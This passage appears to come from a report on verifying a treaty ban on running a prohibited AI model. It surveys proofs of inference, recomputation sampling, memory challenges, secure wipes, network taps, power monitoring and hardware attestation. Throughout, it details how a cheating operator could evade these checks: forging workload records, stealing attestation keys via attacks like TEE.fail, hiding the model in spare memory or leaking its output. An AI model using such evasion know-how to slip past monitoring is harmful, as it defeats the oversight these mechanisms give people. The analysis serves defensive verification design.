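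A method named after the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds shows how a check can be cheaper than the work. Suppose the prover claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third table *C*, and each table has 8,192 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication takes about 5.5 × 10¹¹ multiplications of single numbers. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers *r* and test whether

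*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

This takes about 2 × 10⁸ multiplications, some 2,700 times fewer than recomputing *C*. If even one number in *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proofs of inference apply related tests to a whole model. The software derives the random numbers from hashes of the prover's commitments, so the prover can't choose numbers that would hide an error. It also masks the values that would reveal the weights.

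Making the proof takes a lot of computation because the prover has to commit to a huge number of intermediate values. In February 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that it takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still put the multiple in the thousands.

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers from universities and cryptography companies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists checks on AI pacing requirements as one possible use. The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one H100 proved about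 110 tokens per second and that the proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, across the test runs, making a proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. The figure was about 94 when the ordinary system was at its heaviest tested load. The prover also takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The verifier needs only an ordinary processor and about 17 seconds per proof.

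At these speeds, a treaty-sized sample looks manageable. One H100 could prove 2,995 requests of 1,024 tokens in under eight hours, and the verifier could check them in about 14 hours. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that speed falls to about 17 tokens per second when the prover handles one request at a time, so it should make the proofs in batches.

By default, each FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after a text of up to 1,024 tokens, as Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable*. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. Neither setting checks the random choice of tokens that most services use, and a reply that has been cut short still passes as complete.

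Solberg's own system covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. It took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights, and proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. That ratio isn't directly comparable with FlashProve's, because Solberg measured it against a different kind of serving software. The larger drawback is that Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model's weights. A verifier that requested 2,995 proofs a week would reach that number in the seventh week.

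*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an even faster method that checks only part of the computation. The prover commits to all the intermediate values in a run. The verifier then follows a random path from the output back to the input and checks the arithmetic along it. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The method can detect a model that behaves very differently from the declared one, but it doesn't guarantee that every step was correct, and each check reveals some of the weights.

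### Integer models and software errors

FlashProve and Sable replace the model's rounded arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, because cryptographic proofs need a calculation with one correct result. This change produces a slightly different model. FlashProve's version picked a different top token from the usual 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. For Solberg's main test model, the figure was 13.7%. The prover would have to use the whole-number version for its real work, or some honest answers would have no valid proof.

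In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by proving that the original calculation stayed within agreed rounding limits. The system samples pieces of each response, using the same formula as above. At its default settings, however, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. That may be acceptable to a customer checking whether a company is quietly using a cheaper model, but under a treaty it would allow *M* to generate almost half of all output. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples per response from 315 to 2,073 and increases the work of proving them by a factor of about 6.6. Song has so far proved full responses only from small models.

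A mistake in the proof software could also cause it to accept false statements. These systems do arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, as a clock wraps around at 12, and Solberg notes that a prover could exploit an equation that is true with wraparound but false in ordinary arithmetic. Anthropic had a computer check its main security proofs in the formal language Lean. But according to Pogorelec, the company doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system. Both states would need to examine the code themselves before a treaty relied on FlashProve.

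### How sampling makes a high cost bearable

If a proof takes *c* times as much computation as the original work and the prover has to prove a share *s* of that work, the extra computation is *c* × *s* times the original. At *c* = 95, proving one request in 95,000 adds 0.1% to the prover's computation.

The same reasoning can make much higher overheads look acceptable. Earlier in 2026, one analyst measured an overhead of more than a millionfold on tiny models. Part of the gap with FlashProve arises because the analyst reproduced the chip's exact rounding, and a version using whole numbers was about ten times faster. Even at a millionfold overhead, the analyst argued, setting aside 0.1% of a data center's computing would be enough to prove one token in a billion. A cheater could then expect to produce about a billion false tokens before a proof caught one.

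The analyst accepted that limit because the goal was to stop secret training. It is far too loose for a promise not to run *M* at all, since a billion tokens is roughly 750 million words. FlashProve's lower overhead helps, but not enough on the same budget. If the prover secretly used *M* to answer 10,000 requests and had to prove one request in 95,000, the verifier would have only a 10% chance of catching it.

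Recomputation is much more effective for the same amount of computing. If a re-run takes as much computing as the original work, 0.1% of the computing is enough to re-run one request in a thousand, and the chance of catching at least one of those 10,000 requests is above 99.99%. The main advantage of zero-knowledge proofs is therefore secrecy, because no machine that the verifier controls has to handle the prover's weights or its users' questions. A verifier could require proofs for the most sensitive workloads and use re-runs for the rest.

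Researchers also disagree about how much of a conversation each proof has to cover. Cryptographers told one analyst that proving a single token means proving the calculations for every earlier token too. With 10,000 tokens of earlier text, the proof would take about 10,000 times as much computation. The analyst replied that the model already stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the prover could commit to these and prove only the latest step. Other random samples would test the earlier steps.

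Proving only a sample of steps takes less computation and seems workable, but it gives a weaker guarantee than proving the whole conversation. A proof of one step shows that the token follows from the stored results, not that those results are genuine. A prover might falsify the results at a few early steps so that *P* then produces the text the prover wants, and nearly every later step would pass. Baker and colleagues warn that re-runs have a similar problem, because random sampling is unlikely to catch a forged record whose errors occur only at rare transition points. Proving the whole conversation closes this gap, which is a good reason to do the extra computation when the text is short.

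### What a valid proof leaves out

Song's proofs show that a provider has a valid calculation of the answer, but not which GPU performed it. That is enough for a paying customer, because a company that recreated the calculation afterwards would save nothing. A treaty prover, however, isn't trying to save computing power. It could run *M* on eight listed chips while other chips produced answers from *P*. If it then recorded those answers as the listed chips' output, every re-run would match and every proof would be valid.

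The prover could also run *M* and record nothing. Sampling can't find this work, because the verifier draws its samples from the record. *f* counts only false entries, so it can be zero even if *M* runs every day. To find unrecorded work, the verifier needs evidence of what the chips were doing that doesn't come from the prover's entries.

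## Looking for work that was never recorded

To find a job that the prover left out of the record, the verifier has to start from the hardware. A chip has a fixed amount of memory and can do only so much work per second. If the verifier can show that permitted work used nearly all of both, there was no room for *M*. The verifier can also check whether the data crossing the building's cables or the electricity the chips draw contradicts the record.

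### Leaving no room

A server with eight 192-gigabyte chips has 1,536 gigabytes of chip memory. Suppose that it serves a permitted model *P* which, like *M*, has a trillion weights, and that each of *P*'s weights is stored in one byte. Those weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and leave 536. The 4-bit form of *M* needs 500, so it would fit beside *P*. Proving that *P* is in memory therefore does not rule out that *M* is there too.

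*P* needs the remaining space to store intermediate results for every conversation. A conversation of 128,000 tokens takes 66 gigabytes, so 536 gigabytes hold eight. The two sides could reserve 200 gigabytes for three such conversations and fill the other 336 with random data. *M*'s weights would then no longer fit, but the server could handle fewer than half as many long conversations at once. Alternatively, the prover could keep the space and commit to the intermediate results, which a checking machine can reproduce by re-running *P*. The verifier would also have to cover the server's ordinary memory, often another terabyte or two, because the owner could keep *M* there and slowly feed it to the chips piece by piece.

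Computing time is harder to fill. If *P* uses all its weights for every token, the chips have to read the full 1,000 gigabytes in each round, which adds one token to every conversation in a batch. An MI300X reads about 5.3 terabytes per second from its memory, so eight of them read 42.4 terabytes per second, enough for at most 42 rounds. If the record shows 38 rounds per second and re-runs confirm the output, *P*'s weights account for about 90% of the possible memory traffic. Even on a server that exceptionally busy, the spare 4.4 terabytes per second would let the 4-bit version of *M* add almost nine tokens per second to each of its conversations.

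*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests a fuller version of this accounting. The verifier would simulate the prover's hardware, work out how much memory, memory traffic and arithmetic the checked jobs should use, and compare the result with the number of tokens the chips produced. This could expose a large gap. But of the two limits, memory seems much more useful for a strict ban, because *M* can run in whatever seconds are spare, while even a single answer at normal speed requires hundreds of gigabytes.

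### Timed questions about memory

A *memory challenge* tests what a machine is holding. It is a timed question that the machine can answer quickly enough only if it has certain data in its own memory. One round could work like this:

1. The verifier chooses a random location in memory and sends it with a fresh nonce.
2. The server reads the block of data at that location and returns a hash of the block and the nonce.
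3. A timer that the verifier controls records how long the answer took.
4. The verifier checks the hash. If the memory should contain random data, the verifier can generate the same data itself. If it should contain *P*'s weights, a checking machine that holds *P* can do this without showing the weights to the verifier.

A wrong answer means the data is missing or altered, and a late one suggests the server had to fetch or recompute it. Random data is better filler than trained weights because it can't be compressed, while weights can often be compressed a little to free some space.

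A few random questions are enough to detect a model as large as *M*. If the 4-bit copy displaces 500 of the server's 1,536 gigabytes, each question has about a one in three chance of hitting missing data. By the sampling formula used for the workload record, 20 questions would all miss it less than once in 2,000 attempts. Finding a single missing gigabyte with 95% confidence would take about 4,600 questions, which is manageable when each answer takes microseconds.

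The timing has to rule out the server fetching data from outside its own memory. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* reports that a server reads its own memory in about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server's memory takes 1 to 2 microseconds, even over the fast links that AI data centers use. One of the fastest solid-state drives needs about 3 microseconds on average. The verifier can measure a constant cable delay and subtract it, but variation in the delay could hide a fetch from elsewhere. In one set of measurements of the connection between a processor and a network card, 99.9% of delays fell within 80 nanoseconds of one another, which is a tenth of the gap between a 200-nanosecond local read and a 1-microsecond remote one.

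These measurements are of separate components, and nobody had combined them by mid-2026. The same working paper reported no demonstration in which a timer on the network distinguished data in one server's memory from data in its neighbor's. Ordinary network software would add far more than 80 nanoseconds of variation, so the server would need specially tuned software to answer the questions. A timer close to the memory would be more precise, but could mean buying and guarding one device for every server. The paper therefore treats memory challenges as an optional addition to network taps.

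The verifier must also send its queries at unpredictable times, as with the snapshots of a chip's weights. Frequent queries interrupt the permitted work, and nobody has yet written a general protocol that covers weights, conversation data and everything else a busy server holds while letting the server run more or less normally.

### Timing a chip that has no time to spare

On a smaller scale, *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) showed that timing a program can expose very slight tampering. The test used an Nvidia A100, an AI chip from the generation before the H100. The program computes a checksum of its own code, starting from a random challenge, while keeping all 108 of the chip's processor groups busy. Any instruction an attacker adds slows the program down, because the chip has no idle capacity to run it. A verifying program in an Intel enclave on the same server measures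 the time and checks the result.

The unaltered program took 0.4941 seconds on average, and Ivanov and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 0.4964 seconds. They then added a single no-op instruction to a loop of 428 instructions. The minimum time rose to 0.4966 seconds, just above the threshold. At this setting, roughly one in 200 runs of the unaltered program would also raise an alarm, and the verifier would have to repeat the run.

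The test took up all of the A100's computing time, but its checksum covered only about half a megabyte of the chip's 40 gigabytes of memory. A model could have been stored in the rest, though it couldn't have run until the test finished. To keep the chip secure afterwards, SAGE launches the approved program directly from the checking program, and the approved program must then occupy the whole chip. An inference engine waiting for the next question doesn't do that.

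A stricter version of the checksum, designed to catch an attacker who runs altered code beside a clean copy, used only 75% of the chip's peak performance. Another variant reached 100%, but an AMD processor took more than eight minutes to compute the expected answer. Ivanov and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could change the software but not the hardware or firmware, and that someone trustworthy knew exactly which hardware the server contained. In a treaty, the prover owns both the chip and the processor whose enclave times the chip.

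Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, moved the timer to a separate device. They tested a RockPro64, a small circuit board with an ARM processor of the kind found in many consumer devices, and timed it with a Raspberry Pi Pico W. Their procedure, MULTIPASS, reads memory in a random order and updates a running result *R* with every word *v*:

*R*′ = (*Rx* + (*v* ⊕ *s*)) mod *p*.

Here *p* is a large prime number, *x* is a random number from the verifier, *s* is a coefficient that the board computes from other random numbers, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't speed up the computation. If a hidden program occupies any of the checked memory, the original contents have to be kept in slower storage, and the processor has to fetch them on every pass.

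MULTIPASS read 192 kilobytes of fast memory 500 times in about 9.6 seconds. Moving a single word to the board's main memory on each pass added about 4 milliseconds, and moving it to a faster alternative added about 1. Clean runs typically varied by less than 0.2 milliseconds. Doku and Dinda tried three statistical tests on 50 runs of each kind, and all three caught every altered run. Two raised no false alarms, and the third raised them in 9% of cases when set up to detect the faster alternative.

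This method is hard to scale. One pass over the board's full 4 gigabytes took 28 minutes. At that speed, the 192 gigabytes on one AI chip would take about 22 hours. A better processor would be faster, but MULTIPASS works strictly step by step, so an AI chip's ability to do thousands of calculations at once would help little. The guarantee also depends on steady clock speeds, a tamper-proof timing link, and a prover that cannot modify the board. For data-center memory, asking random questions about a full memory looks more practical than reading all of it.

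### Wiping a server and proving it

Memory challenges can also establish a clean start. The verifier makes the prover overwrite all its memory with data that leaves no space for anything else, checks that the data is there, and then allows the prover to load approved software and weights. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes a version called *proof of secure erasure* for Amodo's first experiments.

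Sending enough random data over the network to fill a rack's memory and disks, about 500 terabytes, would take two to three hours at 400 gigabits per second. Amodo instead has the machine generate the data from a short seed, but a cheating prover could then store only the seed and recompute each block when the verifier asks for it.

The solution is to make every block expensive to recompute. The contents of location *n*, called its label, depend on the labels of several earlier locations *p*₁ to *p*ₖ:

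*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n*, *L*(*p*₁), …, *L*(*p*ₖ)).

A prover that has thrown away a label can recompute it only after rebuilding the labels it depends on. The verifier sets a time limit and uses only labels that take more hashes to rebuild than the machine could compute in that time. Amodo assumed a limit of one millisecond. Its test processor can compute 40,900 hashes in that time, and each usable label takes at least 65,536 to rebuild.

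Making the labels this hard to rebuild takes much more work, because the machine must compute many intermediate labels that it later discards. With one large network of labels, filling 130 gibibytes would have taken about 61 hours and 9.1 trillion hashes, over 2,000 times the number of labels stored. Splitting the memory into smaller sections, each only just hard enough to rebuild, greatly reduced this work. From speed tests on an H200 and a server processor, samdorey estimated that wiping the chip memory and ordinary memory of a compute tray in one of Nvidia's GB200 racks would take 43 minutes. (An earlier version of the figures left out part of the security requirement.) The only complete machine that the post describes wiping is a Raspberry Pi 5, a palm-sized computer with 2 gigabytes of memory and an attached drive.

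Disks are the slowest part to wipe. A one-terabyte drive advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes per second slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of disk space in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours. A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up about 3% of the prover's computing time, not counting the time needed to reload data. A 24-hour wipe would take up a seventh even if it happened only once a week.

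Some memory remains unwiped because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to do the wipe. On the Raspberry Pi, Amodo overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes, as well as the whole attached drive. For a large server, samdorey thinks a minimal operating system should leave less than 1 gibibyte unwiped. This is about 0.2% of what *M* needs at 4 bits, so that space could hide a small program but not the model. The team had not yet worked out how to wipe the memory in network switches.

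Solid-state drives present a bigger risk, because they contain spare storage that the computer cannot address directly. A typical reserve is about 7%, which on 15 terabytes comes to roughly one terabyte, or enough for *M* at one byte per weight. Amodo plans to test several ways to shorten the wipe:

- writing to all the drives in parallel
- using the AI chips to generate the data for the disks
- wiping only part of each system at a time
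- redesigning data centers so that storage is separate from the computing trays

Separate storage seems the most promising of these, because it removes both the slowest part of the wipe and the hidden reserve. The rack would then reload *P* from a shared store whose contents the verifier has checked against the allow-list. With no disks in the rack, inspectors could also clear most of its memory by cutting the power for long enough, which may be simpler than generating trillions of hashes.

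The one-millisecond limit leaves too little time to recompute a label, but the prover could still fetch it from a neighboring server in 1 or 2 microseconds. All connected machines must therefore be full at the same moment or disconnected from one another. Otherwise the prover could move *M* from server to server before the wipe reaches it.

### Fixing a hash of all traffic

A wipe shows that *M* was absent at one moment. What happens next depends partly on incoming data. Cankaya and colleagues designed network taps that would hash this data as it passes. Their Secure Gateway Device sits just inside the point where the data center decrypts incoming traffic, so it handles readable questions and answers. It overwrites the parts of each data packet where the prover could hide a message, such as connection numbers, and removes timing patterns. Both sides contribute to the random numbers it uses,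 so neither can choose them.

The hashes let the verifier sample something other than the prover's own entries. If it picks a hash of outgoing traffic, the prover has to produce the hashed data and name the recorded job that generated it. A checking machine then reruns that job. If no recorded job reproduces the data, the traffic came from something missing from the record. The sample can therefore include an answer from *M* even if the prover never logged it.

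Similar equipment is in everyday use. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* notes that Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic. The part that removes hidden messages is less mature. The most advanced version so far is a reprogrammed commercial switch, and nobody has built a version with fixed circuits, which would be harder to attack.

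The prover needs a lot of storage. Chat services often send each token in its own package, which adds about 200 bytes, so a billion tokens would take up roughly 200 gigabytes instead of 4. A data center also sends out much more than answers, including administrators' logins, file transfers and fault reports. It is unclear whether the prover could explain all of this traffic from the data that came in. Any traffic it can't explain would need a strict limit, or *M*'s answers could be sent in it.

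These taps don't stop *M* from running inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues are also developing taps for the links inside the data center. Those taps could capture a model's intermediate results, but a copy of *M* that fits in one server would send very little over the links.

Even a well-guarded building leaks a little information, for instance through radio waves or power lines. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* considers it much more achievable to hold such leaks below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At that rate, stealing a trillion weights would take centuries, but text is much smaller. At 4 bytes per token, a leak of 1,000 bits per second could carry about 31 tokens per second, or 2.7 million per day. Taps could therefore prevent the prover from secretly offering *M* to many customers, but they would be much less effective against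 a small research team that needs only a few pages of answers.

Taps provide stronger evidence about incoming data than about outgoing data. Suppose that a rack has no disks, the verifier has just wiped it, and its tapped link accepts at most 10 megabytes per second, enough for about 50,000 tokens per second with their packaging. *P* arrives separately from the approved store. Bringing in the 500 gigabytes of *M* over the link would take nearly 14 hours, so wiping the rack every 12 hours would prevent *M* from finishing loading. The tap would also hash every byte of *M* that arrived.

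This protection weakens if *M* and *P* are close relatives, because the prover might then need to send only the differences. Sending 10 gigabytes of differences would take less than 17 minutes. The verifier would have to rely on the hashes to find the differences, or keep all close relatives of *M* off the allow-list. The second option is safer, but it may exclude models that the prover is otherwise entitled to use.

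### Measuring the electricity

A chip draws power even for work that nobody declares. In the supply-current experiment described earlier, Kimpson trained the detector on permitted inference and idle time, then disguised prohibited training in five ways. The detector still flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training.

Its one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work would be a problem on a larger scale. If every chip in a fleet of 100,000 produced false alarms at that rate, the verifier would receive about 273,000 a day. However, one alarm is too few to estimate the true rate. A treaty could also reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row or combining evidence from neighboring chips, but both would probably make short violations harder to catch.

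The reference recording can be incomplete or corrupted. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the detector's alarm was on for 99.97% of declared idle time, so the mistake was obvious. A recording corrupted by secret training is more dangerous because the detector can then miss hidden training without any warning. To rule this out, the verifier would have to know for certain what the chip was running during the reference recording, which is the problem the sensor was supposed to solve.

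The larger limitation for a ban on *M* is that the detector distinguishes training from inference but does not distinguish one served model from another. It could still expose work on a chip that is supposed to be idle. When the reference recording left out idle time, the detector raised alarms on idle time, which suggests that an idle chip looks very different from a working one. If the record lists eight chips as idle overnight but their electrical current looks like inference, the record is false, and the verifier can establish this without knowing which model ran. This check would also give the prover a reason to hide *M* among permitted jobs, where the verifier would have to find it with memory challenges and wipes.

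Total power is a weaker guide when a chip is already busy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines a verifier that can trust its power meter but sees nothing else, while the prover controls the workload, the number formats, the clock speeds and the idle settings. In simplified form, the power reading is

power = overhead + (energy per operation × operations per second).

The verifier knows only the left-hand side. Suppose that a chip draws 600 watts, of which 100 are overhead. The declared work could use the other 500 watts if the chip runs it inefficiently, or 350 if the prover chooses a more efficient number format and clock speed. A prover that claims to run the inefficient version but runs the efficient one has 150 watts left for *M*, and the meter would read 600 in both cases.

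Kimpson's detector uses the pattern of the current over time, so this argument doesn't rule it out. But a prover that controls the clocks and the workload can alter that pattern too, and five disguises are a small sample of what a state could try. A verifier could narrow the uncertainty by fixing the clock speeds and number formats in the allow-list and measuring *P* under those settings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* also assumes that the declared work ran, which only a method such as recomputation can establish. It further assumes that nobody can forge the meter's readings, although under a treaty the meter would be in a building that the prover controls.

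## Protecting the chips against the state that holds them

Signed reports, workload certificates and on-chip meters are good evidence only while each chip's signing key stays inside the chip. The prover keeps the chips in its own buildings for years, can take some to a laboratory, and can buy identical ones to practise on. The verifier needs to know how long it would take the prover to extract a key, and whether anyone would notice.

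### Levels of attacker

Whether a chip is secure depends on who is attacking it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes attackers by how much they will spend and how much they mind being caught. A minimal adversary spends little and badly wants to avoid discovery. A covert adversary spends heavily but still wants to stay hidden, and an open adversary spends very heavily and doesn't care who finds out. The prover is a covert adversary, because a state that didn't mind discovery could leave the agreement. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen's covert cheating, in which dozens of employees took part in technical changes that let its cars wrongly pass emissions tests. They think a state could assign hundreds of specialists to a secret operation.

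*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts attackers by their resources instead. Commercial firms would mostly exploit software flaws. Well-funded groups outside government could also physically attack selected chips, using equipment sold on the open market. States have access to semiconductor laboratories where specialists can reverse-engineer a chip and alter its circuits.

The most detailed of these scales is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND that divides attacks into five categories. The lowest is an amateur attempt by one person with a few days and up to $1,000. The fourth is a standard operation by a leading state agency, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. The top category, OC5, covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, in which about 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge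 work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Because the prover already owns the hardware, it can spend the whole budget on opening the chips, whereas the thieves RAND was concerned with would first have to reach them.

### What a stolen key can do

A prover who extracts the attestation key of a server's host processor can copy it to a laptop. When the verifier sends a fresh nonce, the laptop can return it in a validly signed report that lists the approved software. The verifier can tell from the nonce that the report is new, but not which machine produced it. Gloria Z points out that anyone with a chip's key can in principle produce valid reports for any software without having the chip.

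The laptop can do the same with everything else the key signs, inventing workload certificates, counter readings and idle messages that agree with one another and show the server running *P* all day. If the prover also has the keys of the server's eight GPUs, making nine keys in all, it can supply their reports too and hide a full copy of *M* running on the real server.

Evidence from the verifier's own network taps and current sensors is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a chip's signature. Recomputation would still work, unless the prover had other chips produce the recorded answers from *P*.

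A signature also doesn't show whether someone has copied the key. If the verifier learns of the theft in June, it may not be able to tell whether the key was stolen in May or in February, before the period began. The prover can't rewrite commitments that the verifier already holds, but it may have used the stolen key to make them.

### Physical attacks published in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published TEE.fail, a physical attack on servers that run confidential virtual machines, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. According to The Hacker News (2025), they extracted keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including private signing keys and, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. It also reported that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research.

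*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review on an Ethereum research forum, adds that the researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, which passed at Intel's highest trust level. It says this takes about 15 minutes. The equipment would fit the budget of RAND's lowest category, although few amateurs could have devised the method.

The attack also affected Nvidia's GPUs through the host processor. Nvidia's scheme uses the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor, so breaking the virtual machine's protection also breaks GPU attestation, according to the researchers quoted by SecurityWeek. The summary in security expert Bruce Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* lists the latest protections from all three chipmakers as defeated.

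Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks out of scope for their products. Intel repeated this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice that covers three generations of server processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. AMD responded the same way to a separate finding, described in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, that could let an attacker with access to the motherboard read or alter what a protected virtual machine is doing.

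When Petrie and Aarne reviewed Nvidia's confidential computing in April 2025, Nvidia did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes RAND's earlier conclusion that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

Locked cages and security cameras deter this kind of key extraction in ordinary data centers, but Gloria Z considers it relatively easy for a state that holds the machines.

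AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, published in August 2026, reports that an attacker with physical access could potentially run their own code on the AMD Security Processor, a part of the chip that SEV-SNP depends on. AMD again placed the attack outside its threat model, but this time it released firmware updates. The first came out in November 2025, nine months before the public announcement. Such delays are normal and give customers time to update, but they also mean that a treaty verifier could spend months accepting reports from machines with a weakness that the prover had already found.

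### Which weaknesses an update can repair

A firmware flaw can let an attacker compromise every chip of a type without touching the hardware. AMD disclosed one that let an attacker with administrator rights load malicious microcode, a processor's lowest level of updatable code. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes another in some Zen 5 processors. The prover has administrator rights on all its machines, so it could exploit such a flaw across its fleet almost at once.

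Updates can close flaws of this kind. In the microcode case, the attestation report shows whether the machine has the fix, so the verifier can reject reports from machines without it. Gloria Z argues that a deployment should count as insecure as soon as a vulnerability in its firmware becomes known and a fix exists. This rule protects later reports, but it can't show what the prover did while only the prover knew about the flaw.

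Every processor of the affected generations has the weakness behind TEE.fail, but an attacker has to repeat the physical work on each server. The forum review notes that a microcode update cannot repair the part of Intel's chips that encrypts memory. Other software measures could reduce the danger, but The Hacker News says they would probably be expensive.

When the verifier knows that a key has leaked, the maker can *revoke* it by marking its certificate as invalid. Every later report signed with that key then fails the check. Whether the chip can get a new identity depends on what the prover stole. A firmware update gives an Nvidia GPU a new attestation key. If the prover stole only the old key, the verifier can reject the old firmware, and the stolen key becomes useless. But a prover that stole the chip's built-in secret can compute the new key as well. The maker can't replace that secret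 because it was fixed in the chip during manufacture, so the verifier can no longer trust that chip's reports.

Revoking every key in a product line, rather than just one, could leave the verifier without signed reports from 100,000 chips. The two sides would then have to switch the chips off, guard them more closely, or continue with evidence that both know to be weak. The agreement should specify in advance which they will do, because otherwise the prover will argue for continuing and the verifier for switching all the chips off.

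*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers it economically implausible even for a state to probe or alter thousands of chips one by one, because of the labor involved. It treats flaws that someone inserts during manufacture as the greater concern. The labor of physical attacks does little to protect a ban on *M*, however, because a state would need to tamper with only eight chips to run it.

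### Seals

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes several properties that people often call "tamper-proof". *Tamper-proof* hardware would defeat every relevant attacker. *Tamper-resistant* hardware makes attacks too expensive for some attackers. *Tamper-evident* hardware lets an inspector notice quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but doesn't stop it. *Tamper-respondent* hardware acts when it detects an attack, for instance by deleting its keys.

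Seals are the simplest form of tamper evidence, and nuclear inspectors already use them. A seal across a server's case should be impossible to remove and replace without leaving a mark. It also needs features that are hard to copy, or the prover could break it and attach a replica. A good seal would expose attacks like TEE.fail, which require access to the inside of the server.

Petrie and Aarne mention Cold War seals that an attacker could apparently defeat, but think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data center's chips without anyone noticing. However, the prover wouldn't need to tamper with a large fraction. If a data center has 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers and the prover has opened one server, a random check of 300 servers has only a 2.4% chance of including it.

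The verifier should therefore check every seal. At two minutes each, 12,500 seals take about 417 hours, or 52 eight-hour days for one inspector. A team of ten could finish in just over a working week. This is tedious but feasible, and cameras that read the seals automatically could shorten it. Inspectors would still learn nothing from the seals between visits, and a prover that had forged one well enough could pass every visit.

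### Enclosures that erase their keys

A tamper-respondent enclosure reacts to a break-in without needing an inspector. In one common design, a fine conducting mesh surrounds the hardware, and a circuit continuously measures the mesh's electrical properties. Breaking through the enclosure disturbs the mesh, and the circuit wipes the keys before the attacker can read them. Other sensors can detect changes in temperature, voltage and radiation. Petrie and Aarne suggest that several sensors should each be able to trigger the response, so that an attacker can't prevent it by disabling just one.

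The sensors need power at all times, including during shipping and power cuts, so they usually need a battery, which can also fail. False alarms are a bigger problem. If each enclosure wiped its keys by mistake once every ten years, 100,000 enclosures would produce about 27 false alarms a day. Each would require an investigation and a new set of keys, and the prover might hide a real attack among the false alarms.

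Erasing a chip's keys protects the credibility of its earlier reports and stops it from making new ones, but the chip can still run *M*. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that each chip frequently send a signed message that all is well, so that someone can go and inspect it if the messages stop.

The enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently to enforce a rule even after a state openly breaks the agreement. Petrie and Aarne discuss doing this with excess voltage, built-in one-time switches or a thin layer of heat-producing material on the chip's surface. They consider tamper evidence enough when the aim is only to verify what the chips have done. This helps because few governments would accept thousands of self-destruct devices in their data centers if a rival might be able to set them off. In the flexHEG design, Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper circuits separate from the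 guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

### Keys drawn from physical irregularities

Two chips from the same production line differ slightly in ways that nobody can control. A *physical unclonable function*, or PUF, measures these differences and turns them into a secret key. The device repeats the measurement and rebuilds the key each time it starts, so it doesn't have to store the key. An attacker who scans the device while it is switched off therefore finds no key to copy.

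Ordinary PUFs use irregularities in a chip's memory cells to give it an identity, but they don't protect the rest of the chip. An enclosure PUF measures the enclosure itself, for instance the electrical properties of a mesh in its wall. If someone drills through the wall, the measurement changes and the device can no longer rebuild the key. This works without a battery, because damage done while the power is off still shows up at the next start.

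Rebuilding the key can take seconds, however, and the circuit must respond to some attacks within milliseconds. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a combined approach in which the circuit first derives the key from the enclosure, then monitors the enclosure and deletes the key if anything changes.

A PUF key is also present in the chip's circuits while the chip is using it, and an attacker might read it then. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those circuits without first destroying the irregularities that produce the key. They also see a problem with using the key to keep a damaged chip from working. The key might unlock firmware that the chip needs, but if every chip uses the same firmware, a single leak by one of the maker's employees would unlock them all.

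### Cameras, guards and inspections

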